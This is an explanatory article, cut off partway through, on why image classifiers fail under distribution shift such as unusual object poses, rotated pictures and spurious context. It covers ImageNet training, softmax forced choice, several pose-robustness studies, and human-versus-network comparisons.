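# Why object recognition fails under rotation, changed light and misleading context

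## How image classifiers are trained and what a distribution shift is

Object recognition is the part of computer vision that names the things in a picture. Most programs that do this are neural networks. Engineers train a network by adjusting its internal numbers on a large set of labelled photographs until it names the objects correctly, rather than by writing rules for what each object looks like. The trained network works well on pictures that resemble those photographs and often much less well on others. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) found in *Strike (with) a Pose* that a classifier that correctly names an upright school bus fails to recognise an overturned one. In an example from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a classifier labels a bird feeder with no bird on it "hummingbird".

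Both errors come from image classifiers, which are models that assign a whole picture to one class from a fixed list.

### Learning from labelled photographs

The best-known collection of such photographs is ImageNet. The full database holds about 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories, but when researchers speak of a classifier trained on ImageNet, they usually mean one trained on a selection of 1,000 classes made for a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built this selection. They searched Flickr and other image search engines for the class names and their synonyms in several languages, then paid online workers to say whether each picture contained the object. They kept a picture only if a convincing majority said yes. The 2012 version has 1,281,167 training pictures,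 with between 732 and 1,300 for each class. The labels are good, with five mistakes among the 1,500 test pictures that the organisers checked by hand.

Training runs as follows. A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, and the network computes from it one score for each of the 1,000 classes. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(s(c)) / (exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(1000)))

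Here s(c) is the score for class c and p(c) is its probability. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the thousand probabilities add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer, and that probability is its confidence.

For each picture, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, as given by the label. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program changes the network's weights slightly to lower the loss on a small batch of pictures, then moves on to the next batch. It goes through the whole training set many times.

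This procedure doesn't specify what makes an object a school bus. A network can lower its loss by using anything in the pictures that goes along with the label, such as the row of windows or the road underneath. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a highway behind a car. The highway doesn't make the object a car, but the two appear together in the training pictures, and ordinary training does nothing to stop a network from relying on the highway. Such a feature is called a spurious feature. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training pictures but fails elsewhere, as a rule based on highways would.

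A network could score well by memorising its training pictures, so researchers measure accuracy, the share of pictures for which the model's first answer is right, on pictures held out from training. For ImageNet, the organisers gathered 150,000 more pictures by the same method as the training pictures and divided them at random into 50,000 for validation, which researchers use while still making design choices, and 100,000 for the final test. The labels of the test pictures are not public, so most papers report accuracy on the validation pictures.

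That figure is a precise estimate of the accuracy to expect on more pictures from the same source. For a classifier that is right 80 percent of the time, the standard error on 50,000 pictures is less than 0.2 of a percentage point. The estimate is not similarly precise for pictures from anywhere else. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that such estimates assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. Without that assumption, or another in its place, nothing can be concluded about accuracy.

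A good score can hide consistent failure on rare kinds of images. Suppose that one school-bus photograph in a thousand shows the bus overturned. The validation set has 50 pictures of each class, so the chance that it contains even one overturned bus is about 5 percent. A classifier that failed on every overturned bus would lose, on average, a tenth of a percentage point on that class. Yet *OOWL500* (Leung, Ho and colleagues, 2021) recounts that both technical papers and the popular press took ImageNet scores as proof that networks recognise objects better than people do.

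### Which pictures people take

An overturned bus is rare both on the road and in ImageNet, but other views are common in life and rare in photographs, because people choose what to photograph and what to post. Leung and colleagues point out that people want to post good pictures, so objects that are poorly lit, out of focus or seen from an unflattering side hardly appear online. The gap between life and photographs differs from class to class. People photograph trees from every direction, while pictures of dogs tend to be close-ups of the face, and the teapots in ImageNet mostly appear in profile. The test pictures come from the same web searches, so they also lack dogs seen from behind, and the test cannot show whether a classifier fails on that view.

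The selection also affects light. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) examined the camera settings stored in the image files of 13 widely used datasets. Between 50 and 80 percent of the photographs were taken with the camera on automatic, so they infer that most are well exposed. The settings also suggest daylight and well-lit rooms. Only about 3 percent of the more than one billion pictures have complete settings on record, so the inference rests on a small and probably unrepresentative share of them. Still, the rest are unlikely to be mainly photographs taken in the dark.

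Training pictures also tend to show objects in a narrow range of places. *PeRFception* (2022) notes that in one collection of object pictures, couches appear in living rooms and motorcycles by roads or garages. The position of objects within the frame varies little too. In COCO, a standard dataset for finding objects in everyday scenes, objects cluster around the middle of the picture and seldom touch the edges, according to *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021).

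ImageNet's screening may have narrowed the range of views further. A picture needed a majority of workers' votes, and a view that people find hard to recognise would presumably lose some, even though the organisers told workers to accept objects that were partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

Making a dataset larger does not by itself fix any of these problems. Several of the datasets that Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined contain hundreds of millions of pictures, but these also come from the web, where people have the same habits in what they photograph and post. A larger dataset will contain more pictures of dogs from behind, but it may still not contain enough.

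### Distribution shift

A model's training distribution is the range of pictures in its training data and how often each kind occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the pictures the model is used on. A shift can occur even when those pictures contain nothing new. For example, there is a shift if a security camera records mostly at night but only some of the training pictures were taken at night. A shift doesn't always cause errors, but it removes the reason to expect the model to do as well in use as it did on the test.

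*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual terms for two kinds of distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of pictures changes, but the list of classes and the correct label for any given picture stay the same. An overturned school bus is an unusual picture, but its correct label is still "school bus". In a semantic shift, the new pictures include classes that were not in the training data. Pictures that contain nothing from the list, such as a feeder without a bird, raise the same difficulty because no label on the list is correct.

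The two can occur together, as when a camera photographs an unknown animal at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) therefore treats them as separate axes along which a picture can differ from the training data. The distinction matters because they call for opposite responses. A good system should give the bus its usual name but decline to name a bird at the empty feeder. A safeguard that rejected every unusual picture would be right about the feeder and wrong about the bus. Alcorn and colleagues make this point about self-driving cars, which can't simply reject an unfamiliar-looking object in the road and have to work out something about it.

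Covariate shifts come in more than one form, which Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate with people in an office. A system that has learned to recognise the staff might see one of them in a party costume it has never seen before, or it might see one colleague wearing another's jacket. In the second case, the face and the jacket are both familiar and only the combination is new. This may be the harder case, because a system that has learned to identify people by their jackets will confidently give the wrong name. Spurious features cause errors in this second way, and an object's context, meaning everything else in the picture, contains many of them.

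For the changes that leave the right answer alone there is a simple formal requirement. Let f(x) be the name that the classifier gives to picture x, and let T be a change that should make no difference, such as a slight tilt of the camera. The classifier is invariant to T if

f(Tx) = f(x)

for every picture x on which the change makes sense. The condition on T is a real one. A half turn makes a 6 into a 9, so a reader of digits should not be invariant to it. Nor is invariance worth anything on its own, since a program that answered "school bus" to every picture would be invariant to everything.

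Depending on the change, T acts either on the picture or on the scene before the camera records it. An object's pose is its position and orientation relative to the camera. An in-plane rotation turns the flat picture, so the same side of the object appears at a different angle, and a computer can produce the new picture by moving the old one's pixels. An out-of-plane rotation turns the object in the scene and brings a different side into view. No operation on the first picture can produce the second, because the first doesn't show the back of the dog. Changes in light can also act on either the picture or the scene. A computer can darken a picture by arithmetic on its pixels, but moving a lamp changes the scene, shifting shadows and highlights in ways that depend on the object's shape.

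The training loss contains no term for invariance. It is computed for each picture separately, so two views of one object count as unrelated examples with the same label. A network can still become invariant to a change through its design, or because the training pictures of a class vary in that way. ImageNet offers little help with out-of-plane rotation because, according to Leung and colleagues, it has a thousand pictures of chairs but no two views of the same chair.

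### Missed, misnamed and falsely detected objects

A system misses an object when it does not report one that is in the picture. It misnames an object when it reports it under the wrong name, and it makes a false detection when it reports an object that is not in the picture. Which of these errors can occur, and which a test can show, depends on the kind of system.

A classifier gives every picture exactly one name, even when none fits. When it fails on the overturned bus, it both misses the bus and wrongly names another class, but the test counts this as one wrong answer. Naming a bird at an empty feeder doesn't lower its score, because every picture in the ImageNet classification test has one correct label from the list of 1,000, and the test therefore has no pictures for which the right answer is "none of these".

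Object detectors draw boxes around objects in a picture and name what is in each box. They can miss an object or draw a box around nothing. *TIDE* (2020), a toolkit for sorting detectors' mistakes, also counts misplaced boxes and duplicate boxes around the same object as errors. Each box has a confidence score, and the user sets the minimum score a box needs to count. Raising that minimum removes false detections but causes more misses. Researchers therefore report both a detector's recall, which is the share of real objects it finds, and its precision, which is the share of its boxes that are right.

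A vision-language model takes pictures and text and answers in text. Because it has no fixed list of classes, it can answer "there is no bird" or "I'm not sure". It can also mention an absent object in an otherwise accurate description, which a classifier cannot do. Scoring free text takes more judgment than matching labels. Kotseruba and Tsotsos count an answer as a factual error if it refers to something not in the picture, and they separately record answers that only ignore the required format. The wording of the question also matters, because a multiple-choice question makes the model choose from a list much as a classifier does, unless the options include "other", as they do in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's questions.

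The literature often also uses "vision-language model" for a different design, of which CLIP is the best-known example. These models convert the picture and each candidate name into a list of numbers, then pick the name whose numbers are closest to the picture's. The user can change the names at will, but CLIP is still a classifier in that it can only choose from the names it is given. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) points out that this set is finite each time, so an object whose name is not in it will get one of the names that are.

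### Why a classifier must name something

The forced choice comes from the softmax formula. Suppose a classifier with only three classes gives a picture the scores −5, −9 and −9. Suppose also that real members of the first class usually score around 10, so all three scores are low and the picture resembles none of the classes. The exponential of −5 is about 0.006738 and that of −9 is about 0.000123, so the three terms add up to roughly 0.006985. The first class still gets 0.006738 / 0.006985, or about 96 percent, and the other two get just under 2 percent each.

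Adding 10 to every score gives 5, 1 and 1 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator by exp(10), which cancels. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, and here the first class leads by 4. The 96 percent means that the first class fits much better than the other two. It doesn't show whether the first class fits well, though a reader will naturally assume that it does.

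One alternative is to judge each class separately with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which turns a single score s into a probability. On the same scores, it gives the first class 0.7 percent and the others about 0.01 percent. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) recommends outputs of this kind for pictures of unknown things. The network has to be trained with them from the start, because the softmax loss also depends only on differences between scores, so in a network trained with softmax a score of −5 has no fixed meaning on its own.

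Another idea is to keep softmax and reject any answer below a certain confidence. This catches pictures whose scores are nearly level, but not those with scores such as −5, −9 and −9, where one is well above the others. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, report that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities for every class. They also doubt that adding an "other" class would work, since no one can collect training examples of everything that isn't on the list. Many detectors do have such a class, usually called "background", which lets them leave part of a picture unnamed.

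None of these measures is sure to help with the bird feeder. Forced choice explains why the classifier gives a label to a picture without a bird, but not why that label is "hummingbird". If the feeder is a spurious feature, it raises the hummingbird score, possibly as high as a real hummingbird would. At that level, the picture passes any threshold low enough to accept real hummingbirds.

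## Familiar objects in unusual poses

The overturned school bus comes from an experiment in which Alcorn and colleagues moved virtual objects around in front of a virtual camera and recorded how a classifier labeled them. They needed a renderer, a graphics program that draws images from 3D models, because nobody has a million photographs of one bus that cover every angle.

### A million random poses

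Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept 30 that looked realistic and that the classifier recognised with high confidence. Each belonged to a different ImageNet class of object that a driver might come across. Twenty were vehicles, and the rest included a traffic light, a park bench, an umbrella and a German shepherd. The classifier, Google's Inception-v3 network, correctly names 77.45 percent of the ImageNet validation pictures.

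The researchers first checked that the artificial look of the pictures did not itself hurt recognition. They stood each object upright and turned it about its vertical axis in steps of 30 degrees, at three distances from the camera. Inception-v3 named 83.23 percent of these usual views correctly. That is slightly better than its accuracy on real photographs, but the score is probably raised by the choice of objects, which were kept partly because they were easy to recognize.

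A pose in this experiment consists of six numbers. Three give the object's sideways position, height and distance. The other three are angles: yaw turns the object about its vertical axis, as on a turntable, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it to one side. These rotations are out-of-plane unless the object turns only within the plane of the picture.

The paper sets out the hunt for errors as an optimisation problem:

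w* = argmax_w f_t(R(w; φ))

w stands for the six pose numbers and φ for everything that stays fixed, such as the object's shape and surface, the light and the background. R is the renderer, which makes a picture from w and φ, and f_t is the probability that the classifier gives to a wrong class t. The solution w* is the pose that maximizes this probability.

The simplest way to find a pose that makes a classifier give a particular wrong name is to try poses at random. A more directed method changes each number describing the pose by a tiny amount, measures how the probability of that name changes, and adjusts the pose to raise it. Alcorn and colleagues tested this method on the 50 wrong names that each object had most often received. It produced the intended wrong name in a median of 92 percent of attempts, compared with 78 percent for a random search limited to promising distances.

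The best-known result comes from random poses, with no optimisation. Alcorn and colleagues drew a million poses of each object under each of three light settings and counted how many the classifier named correctly. Median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09 percent. Accuracy was highest for the umbrella, at 49.88 percent, and lowest for the jeep, at 0.29 percent. The school bus was close to the median, at 3.48 percent.

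Some of the errors must be near misses. The 30 objects include a jeep, a minivan, a minibus and a station wagon, which ImageNet lists as separate classes, so confusing them counts as an error. But near misses can't account for most of the variety, because the 30 objects together received 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet names. The classifier was usually less confident when it was wrong, with a typical confidence of 0.21 against 0.41 for correct answers. Still, the median object received 240 different wrong names with a confidence above 0.7.

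### How much of the 97 percent is due to rotation

The abstract restates the median of 3.09 percent as a claim that classifiers get 97 percent of an object's poses wrong. The sampled poses differ from the usual views in much more than rotation, so 97 percent is not the error rate for rotation alone, though a reader could easily take it that way.

Distance is the largest of the other differences. Alcorn and colleagues sampled it uniformly from a range of 28 units. In a second renderer, set up to match the first, the object was between 2 and 30 units from the camera in the random poses and at 4, 6 or 8 units in the usual views. By those figures, the object was farther away in nearly four fifths of the random poses than in any of the usual views. An object that fills half the width of the frame at 8 units fills about 13 percent of it at 30. Close objects could be too large for the frame, and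 parts of an object could be cut off at any distance because only its centre had to be inside the picture. The background also changed, from white in the usual views to plain grey in the random poses.

Distance clearly affected the answers, and correct ones came mostly from poses near the camera. In another test, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the classifier had named correctly and changed one of the six numbers that define the pose to a random new value. A new distance caused an error in 81 percent of cases, as did a new roll angle. A new pitch angle caused errors in 83 percent and a new yaw angle in 69 percent, while moving the object sideways or up and down caused errors in fewer than half.

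Two other results show that distance does not fully explain the failures either. Alcorn and colleagues ran the same random sampling, with the same range of distances, on three soccer balls, and the classifier failed on only 4 or 5 percent of the pictures. A soccer ball looks much the same from every side. If small size alone ruined recognition, the classifier should have failed often on the soccer balls too, although their bold pattern may help at a distance. Alcorn and colleagues also tested 15 vehicles, keeping each one centred and fairly close and varying only its pitch and roll. The classifier got all 15 vehicles wrong in 83 percent of the sampled poses.

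Rotation alone greatly reduces accuracy, and distance and cropping reduce it further. Because pitch and roll are drawn uniformly from the full circle, only about 0.6 percent of the sampled poses have the object within 10 degrees of upright on both axes. A camera beside a road would see vehicles upright nearly all the time. The 97 percent figure describes the space of possible poses, most of which hardly ever occur, so it would be a poor estimate of the error rate on any street.

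In the paper's single-number test, the smallest turn that caused an error was typically 10.31 degrees of yaw, 8.02 degrees of pitch or 9.17 degrees of roll. Each figure is a minimum over 100 random values, so a single bad angle counts even if most turns of that size cause no error. The starting poses also came from the random sample, where correct answers are confined to small regions, and many of these poses probably lay near the edge of one. The figures therefore don't mean that a classifier usually stops recognizing an upright bus when it tilts by 8 degrees.

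Alcorn and colleagues tested each object in bright, medium and dark light and took the largest difference in accuracy between any two settings. The median of these differences was 2.29 percentage points. They conclude that changing the light would not remove the weakness to pose, and the results support that. But the results don't show that light is unimportant, because the median accuracy was only 3.09 percent. Accuracy that low can hardly fall further, and a difference of 2.29 points is large relative to it.

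### Other networks and training on unusual poses

Alcorn and colleagues tested whether the errors were peculiar to Inception-v3. For each object, they took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misnamed with at least 90 percent confidence and gave the pictures to two other ImageNet classifiers. The median error rate was 99.9 percent for AlexNet and 99.4 percent for ResNet-50.

These rates are only limited evidence that the networks share weaknesses. In another experiment in the same paper, AlexNet got 99.67 percent of random poses wrong, so it could hardly do worse on poses chosen because Inception-v3 got them wrong. AlexNet and ResNet-50 also seldom gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3. The labels matched in 10.1 percent of AlexNet's errors and 27.7 percent of ResNet-50's.

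The object detector YOLOv3 gives a better comparison, because it did well on some of the poses. It was trained on COCO rather than ImageNet, and Alcorn and colleagues used only 13 objects that it could find and name in their usual views. YOLOv3 was right 81.03 percent of the time in random poses that Inception-v3 had named correctly, but only 24.5 percent of the time in poses that Inception-v3 had misnamed. The paper therefore states that 75.5 percent of the errors carry over. Accuracy on the misnamed poses varied widely by object, and YOLOv3 recognised the school bus in only 0.3 percent of them but the umbrella in 67 percent.

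A likely reason for the overlap is that both sets of training photographs lack the same views. Alcorn and colleagues took misnamed poses and searched the training photographs of the object's class for the most similar ones, using AlexNet's internal features to measure similarity. Even the closest matches for the cell phone, the school bus and the garbage truck mostly showed the object quite differently.

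Poses that cause these failures also occur in real photographs. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified and posed their 3D models to match. The classifier also misclassified 98.3 percent of the rendered copies of photographs that looked unlike those in ImageNet. Because they had chosen only misclassified photographs, the test does not measure how common such poses are.

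If missing views are the cause, adding them to the training data should help. Alcorn and colleagues trained an AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 misclassified poses of each of the 30 objects. Its error rate on new random poses of those objects fell from 99.67 to 6.7 percent. On seven unseen 3D models from the same classes, such as a second school bus, the error rate fell only from 99.81 to 89.2 percent.

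The network had mostly learned to recognise 30 particular models from any side, and little of this carried over to other objects in the same classes. This is less surprising because each class had only one model in unusual poses. Alcorn and colleagues also suspect that the network took a shortcut, using the grey background shared by all the added pictures to tell them from ordinary ImageNet pictures. They thought that many more 3D objects might give a better result, but they had no large collection of good enough quality to test this.

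### Rotation at a fixed distance

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) removed several of these complications by keeping the object near the centre of the picture at a fixed distance and turning it about one axis at a time in two-degree steps. Their dataset, ObjectPose, has 27,540 pictures of 17 objects, each shown against two fitting photographs and a plain grey background. They chose only objects that ResNet-50 named correctly in more than 90 percent of the baseline pictures, which show the object within 10 degrees of upright, so a poor 3D model was unlikely to explain later failures.

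They tested 38 classifiers, with between 22 million and 645 million adjustable weights, trained on between about a million and 3.6 billion pictures. Every one did worse on the turned objects, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average. These losses are serious, but much smaller than a fall from 83 percent to 3 percent.

Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained on ImageNet and 300 million roughly labelled pictures, had the smallest drop. Networks trained on more data generally had smaller drops, while the type of network and the kind of training loss made little difference. But more data was not enough by itself. A smaller network trained in the same way on the same pictures did no better than many networks trained on far fewer, and a family of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures did not beat EfficientNet-L2. EfficientNet-L2 was also trained on artificially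 rotated and slanted copies of the pictures, which may have helped even though they show no new sides of an object.

Accuracy fell as the angle of rotation grew, reached its lowest point near 90 degrees and then partly recovered. A plausible reason is that the rotation changes which side of the object the camera sees. When a truck rolls by 90 degrees, a roadside camera sees its roof or underside, which appear in few photographs. After another 90 degrees the truck is upside down, but the camera sees its side again, including the wheels and windows.

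A person might make some of the remaining errors too. EfficientNet-L2 named the wrong kind of shark for a hammerhead whose head was out of sight, but the picture didn't show which kind it was. Other errors are harder to excuse, such as labelling a tank at 90 degrees as a shield, a cannon as a harp or a guillotine, and a bicycle, in many poses, as a unicycle.

Abbas and Deny also varied size and rotation separately and together, which helps to make sense of the 97 percent. Shrinking an upright object hurt most networks badly but the best ones only slightly. When they combined smaller sizes with rotation about all three axes, the drops grew to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, a simple product predicted the result well:

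p(right when small and turned) = p(right when small) × p(right when turned)

A network that recognizes 70 percent of small objects and 80 percent of rotated ones should recognize about 56 percent of objects that are both small and rotated (0.7 × 0.8). Each further difficulty lowers this figure again. Accuracy can therefore fall close to zero on random poses in which the object is rotated, distant and partly outside the frame, even if none of these changes would lower it that far alone.

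These pictures are all artificial, so Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on real objects, using CO3D, a dataset of videos that people made by walking around things such as benches, toasters and bicycles. They compared accuracy on about 10,000 frames from ten classes with accuracy on the same classes in ImageNetV2, a follow-up to ImageNet made up of ordinary web photographs. Accuracy was 5.2 percentage points lower on CO3D on average, but four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both.

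The 5.2-point gap between ImageNetV2 and CO3D is small. ImageNetV2 was collected the same way as ImageNet and has no special poses, yet the same networks scored 10.4 points lower on it than on ImageNet. CO3D was filmed by people walking around objects, which shows the back of a bench but not its underside, so it tests only the milder changes in pose. It also uses different benches from ImageNetV2, so pose may not account for all of the 5.2 points.

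Some views of objects are unusual in photographs but ordinary for a camera on a ceiling or a shelf. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) tested some of these views in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*. They placed 92 models of household objects in a virtual kitchen and changed one thing at a time. They measured the share of a network's correct answers that stayed correct after the change, so a network didn't lose points for objects it couldn't name before the change. They counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the network's first five guesses.

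Even by this generous standard, the best network lost about 27 percent of its correct answers when the camera moved from a slanted view to one directly overhead. A view level with the object also lowered accuracy sharply. Larger networks and more training data again reduced the losses, but every network still lost some accuracy.

### People and networks on the same pictures

None of these experiments tested people on the same pictures, so part of the networks' drop in accuracy could have come from views that nobody can recognise. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) made the comparison in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*.

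The researchers collected 3D models of 51 objects and rendered each in 180 random orientations, without a background. EfficientNet-L2, the best network from the earlier study, then classified the pictures. For each object, the researchers chose an upright view, a rotated view that EfficientNet classified correctly and a rotated view that it misclassified. EfficientNet classified six objects correctly in all 180 orientations, so these had no misclassified view, which left 147 pictures in total.

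Each picture came with two names to choose from, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. One name was correct. The other was EfficientNet's wrong answer or, if it had been right, usually its second-ranked answer. For the rotated stretcher, the options were "stretcher" and "matchstick".

Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed immediately, which interrupts the brain's processing of the picture. The two names appeared only after the noise. Everyone later went through the same pictures again without a time limit and took two seconds per answer on average. No one saw an object in more than one pose, because recognising it once would have given away the others.

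Ollikka and colleagues gave the same choices to five classifiers, the pure vision networks in the table below, and compared the scores each one gave the two names. They also gave the choices to several models that handle text as well as pictures. They left out EfficientNet because they had used it to help choose the pictures.

| Viewer | Upright objects (%) | Rotated objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
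| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five pure vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

With enough time, people recognised the rotated objects as well as the upright ones. The pure vision networks were nearly perfect on the upright objects but scored about 30 points lower on the rotated ones. That gap understates the loss, because a random guess between two names is right half the time. A viewer who recognises a share k of the pictures and guesses on the rest scores k + (1 − k)/2, so SWAG's 70.1 percent corresponds to recognising only about 40 percent of them. This estimate is rough because the wrong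 name was one that a network was likely to pick, so its guesses may not be right half the time.

When Ollikka and colleagues turned the objects by no more than 10 degrees, the five networks scored between 91.1 and 100 percent. The plain synthetic pictures were therefore not a serious obstacle. Small tilts from upright also did little harm to networks of this generation, which is relevant to the 8-degree figure from 2018.

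The way the pictures were chosen is a more serious concern. Nearly half of the rotated views were included because EfficientNet had failed on them, and neural networks tend to fail on the same pictures. The five networks averaged 54.2 percent on those views, barely above guessing, and 80.0 percent on the views EfficientNet had named correctly. People did equally well on both. Ollikka and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the views EfficientNet had named correctly. People still scored nearly 100 percent, and SWAG scored 82 percent.

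This second group is not a neutral sample either. It leaves out exactly the poses that networks find hardest, so if anything it favours them. A fair figure for random poses should lie between the figures for the two halves. EfficientNet's results on ObjectPose suggest that it gets about 85 percent of unusual poses right, and weighting the halves accordingly gives about 76 percent for the five networks. This is a rough estimate from two different sets of objects, but it is more than 20 points below human performance.

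When people saw the pictures for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy on the rotated objects dropped to 69.8 percent, about the same as the networks'. Their accuracy on the upright objects dropped much less. Viewing time was not the only difference from the unlimited-time condition, where people also had the two names from the start and had seen the picture before. Between 40 and 150 milliseconds, though, only the exposure changed, and accuracy on the rotated objects rose by almost 19 points.

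The brain evidently needs more than 40 milliseconds to process an unusual pose. Ollikka and colleagues consider a gradual build-up of evidence, signals that pass back and forth within the visual system, and exchanges with other parts of the brain, including those that direct the eyes. Eye movements and other exchanges with distant regions probably start too late to explain the gain before 150 milliseconds. A 1985 experiment by Pierre Jolicoeur also suggests that hard poses take extra work, because people took longer to name a sketched object the further it was from upright. The pure vision networks take the same number of steps for every picture and cannot take more for a difficult one. Ollikka and colleagues did not test whether extra steps would give the networks the same benefit.

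### Whether the errors are the same

Hurried people and networks have similar scores, which could mean that a network works like the first moments of human vision. If so, both should fail on the same pictures. Similar accuracy doesn't show that they do, because two viewers can each get 70 percent right and still fail on different pictures. The share of pictures on which they agree is also misleading, since two accurate viewers often agree by chance.

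*Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed a measure called error consistency that corrects for chance. It uses a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of pictures on which both viewers are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. If the viewers have accuracies p and q, then c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

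Suppose a person and a network each name 70 of 100 pictures correctly. The expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If both are right on 49 pictures and both wrong on 9, they agree on 58, so κ is 0 and their errors are unrelated. If both are right on 60 and both wrong on 20, they agree on 80, and κ is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. κ is 1 if they get exactly the same pictures right, and negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails.

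Ollikka and colleagues found that the five networks' errors were more consistent with one another than with the errors of people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds. The difference was far larger than chance would explain. A small part of it comes from the choice of pictures, since all five networks did worse on the half that EfficientNet had misnamed. The networks' accuracies on the two halves would alone produce an error consistency (κ) of about 0.08 between networks whose errors were otherwise independent.

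The measurements for people are also less exact than those for networks. Each person saw only a third of the rotated pictures, so Ollikka and colleagues combined the answers of three people into one complete set of 96. With so few pictures, the κ of a single pair is uncertain by about ±0.2. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines this problem in general and concludes that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too noisy to rank models against each other. In *LAION-C* (2025), which tested newer models on distorted pictures rather than unusual poses, κ between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. People and models therefore agree to some extent, but much less than they would if they recognised objects in the same way.

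Ollikka and colleagues take the results for individual pictures as a sign that networks depend more on details and people more on structure. The networks chose "matchstick" for the rotated stretcher, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it from its overall structure even in 40 milliseconds. People did badly when choosing between "jellyfish" and "lampshade" for a picture of a jellyfish, while the networks did well, possibly because they could use the fine pattern on its surface. Ollikka and colleagues note that a proper test would have to change an object's surface without changing its shape.

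### Models that take pictures and text

The two Gemini models are the exception in the table. Gemini 1.5 Flash was 1.2 points behind people on the rotated objects, a difference of about one picture in a set of fewer than a hundred. GPT-4o and SigLIP, a CLIP-type model, scored above every pure vision network but well below people. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, which was possible because answers outside the two options counted as wrong.

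The cause of Gemini's success is unclear. The vision-language models received the two names with the picture, so they could in principle check each name against it, and people could do something similar. But Claude received the same prompt as Gemini and did much worse, so the prompt doesn't explain the difference between them. Google may have trained Gemini on more pictures, or on more pictures of objects from odd angles. The 3D models were also available online, and Ollikka and colleagues say the training data could have included them. The makers have published too little about the training to show which explanation is right.

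The scores also depend somewhat on how the question is worded. On the pictures that EfficientNet had misnamed, a different wording lowered Gemini's score from 95 to 91 percent and raised GPT-4o's from 76 to 78, while swapping the order of the two names changed nothing. Differences of a few points between these models therefore mean little, but the gap of 30 points or more between Gemini and Claude is too large to be explained by such rewording.

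All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested a related ability in newer vision-language models. On average, nine open-source models correctly judged whether an object had turned between two pictures in 84.2 percent of cases. They correctly judged how the size of the turn compared with 90 degrees in 37.1 percent of cases, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing and 93.3 percent for people. Commercial models did better overall but showed the same pattern.

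A model can name a chair without estimating how far it has turned, so these scores are not evidence that the models would misname it. They do make it less likely that such models recognise a turned object by estimating its rotation and correcting for it. A model trained on enough chairs from enough sides could name the chair without that step, but it would then depend on which sides its training pictures showed, as the classifiers of 2018 did.

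## Rotating or shifting the whole picture

Rotating a picture in its plane or shifting it slightly doesn't change which side of each object is visible, so missing views can't explain the errors that classifiers make after these changes. The errors come partly from the way networks process a picture.

### Small rotations and one-pixel shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated ImageNet pictures by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted them by up to 24 pixels, about a tenth of the picture's width, in each direction. A ResNet-50 classifier named 75.96 percent of the unaltered pictures correctly. With one random rotation and shift per picture, its accuracy fell to 63.39 percent. When the researchers tried 775 combinations of angle and position on every picture and counted only the pictures the network named correctly in all of them,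 accuracy was 31.42 percent.

The lowest figure comes from searching for the worst case, as someone trying to fool the network would. The random figure is the better guide for photographs from a slightly tilted camera. But the worst case also matters in ordinary use when a system records the same thing many times, as a video camera does, because every frame is another chance of an error. Ten random tries per picture were enough to lower accuracy to 47.83 percent.

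Random rotations alone lowered accuracy to 67.90 percent, a larger drop than from random shifts alone, which lowered it to 73.24 percent. For a single photograph, the angles that caused errors were scattered across the range, so a network might be right at 10 degrees, wrong at 12 and right again at 15.

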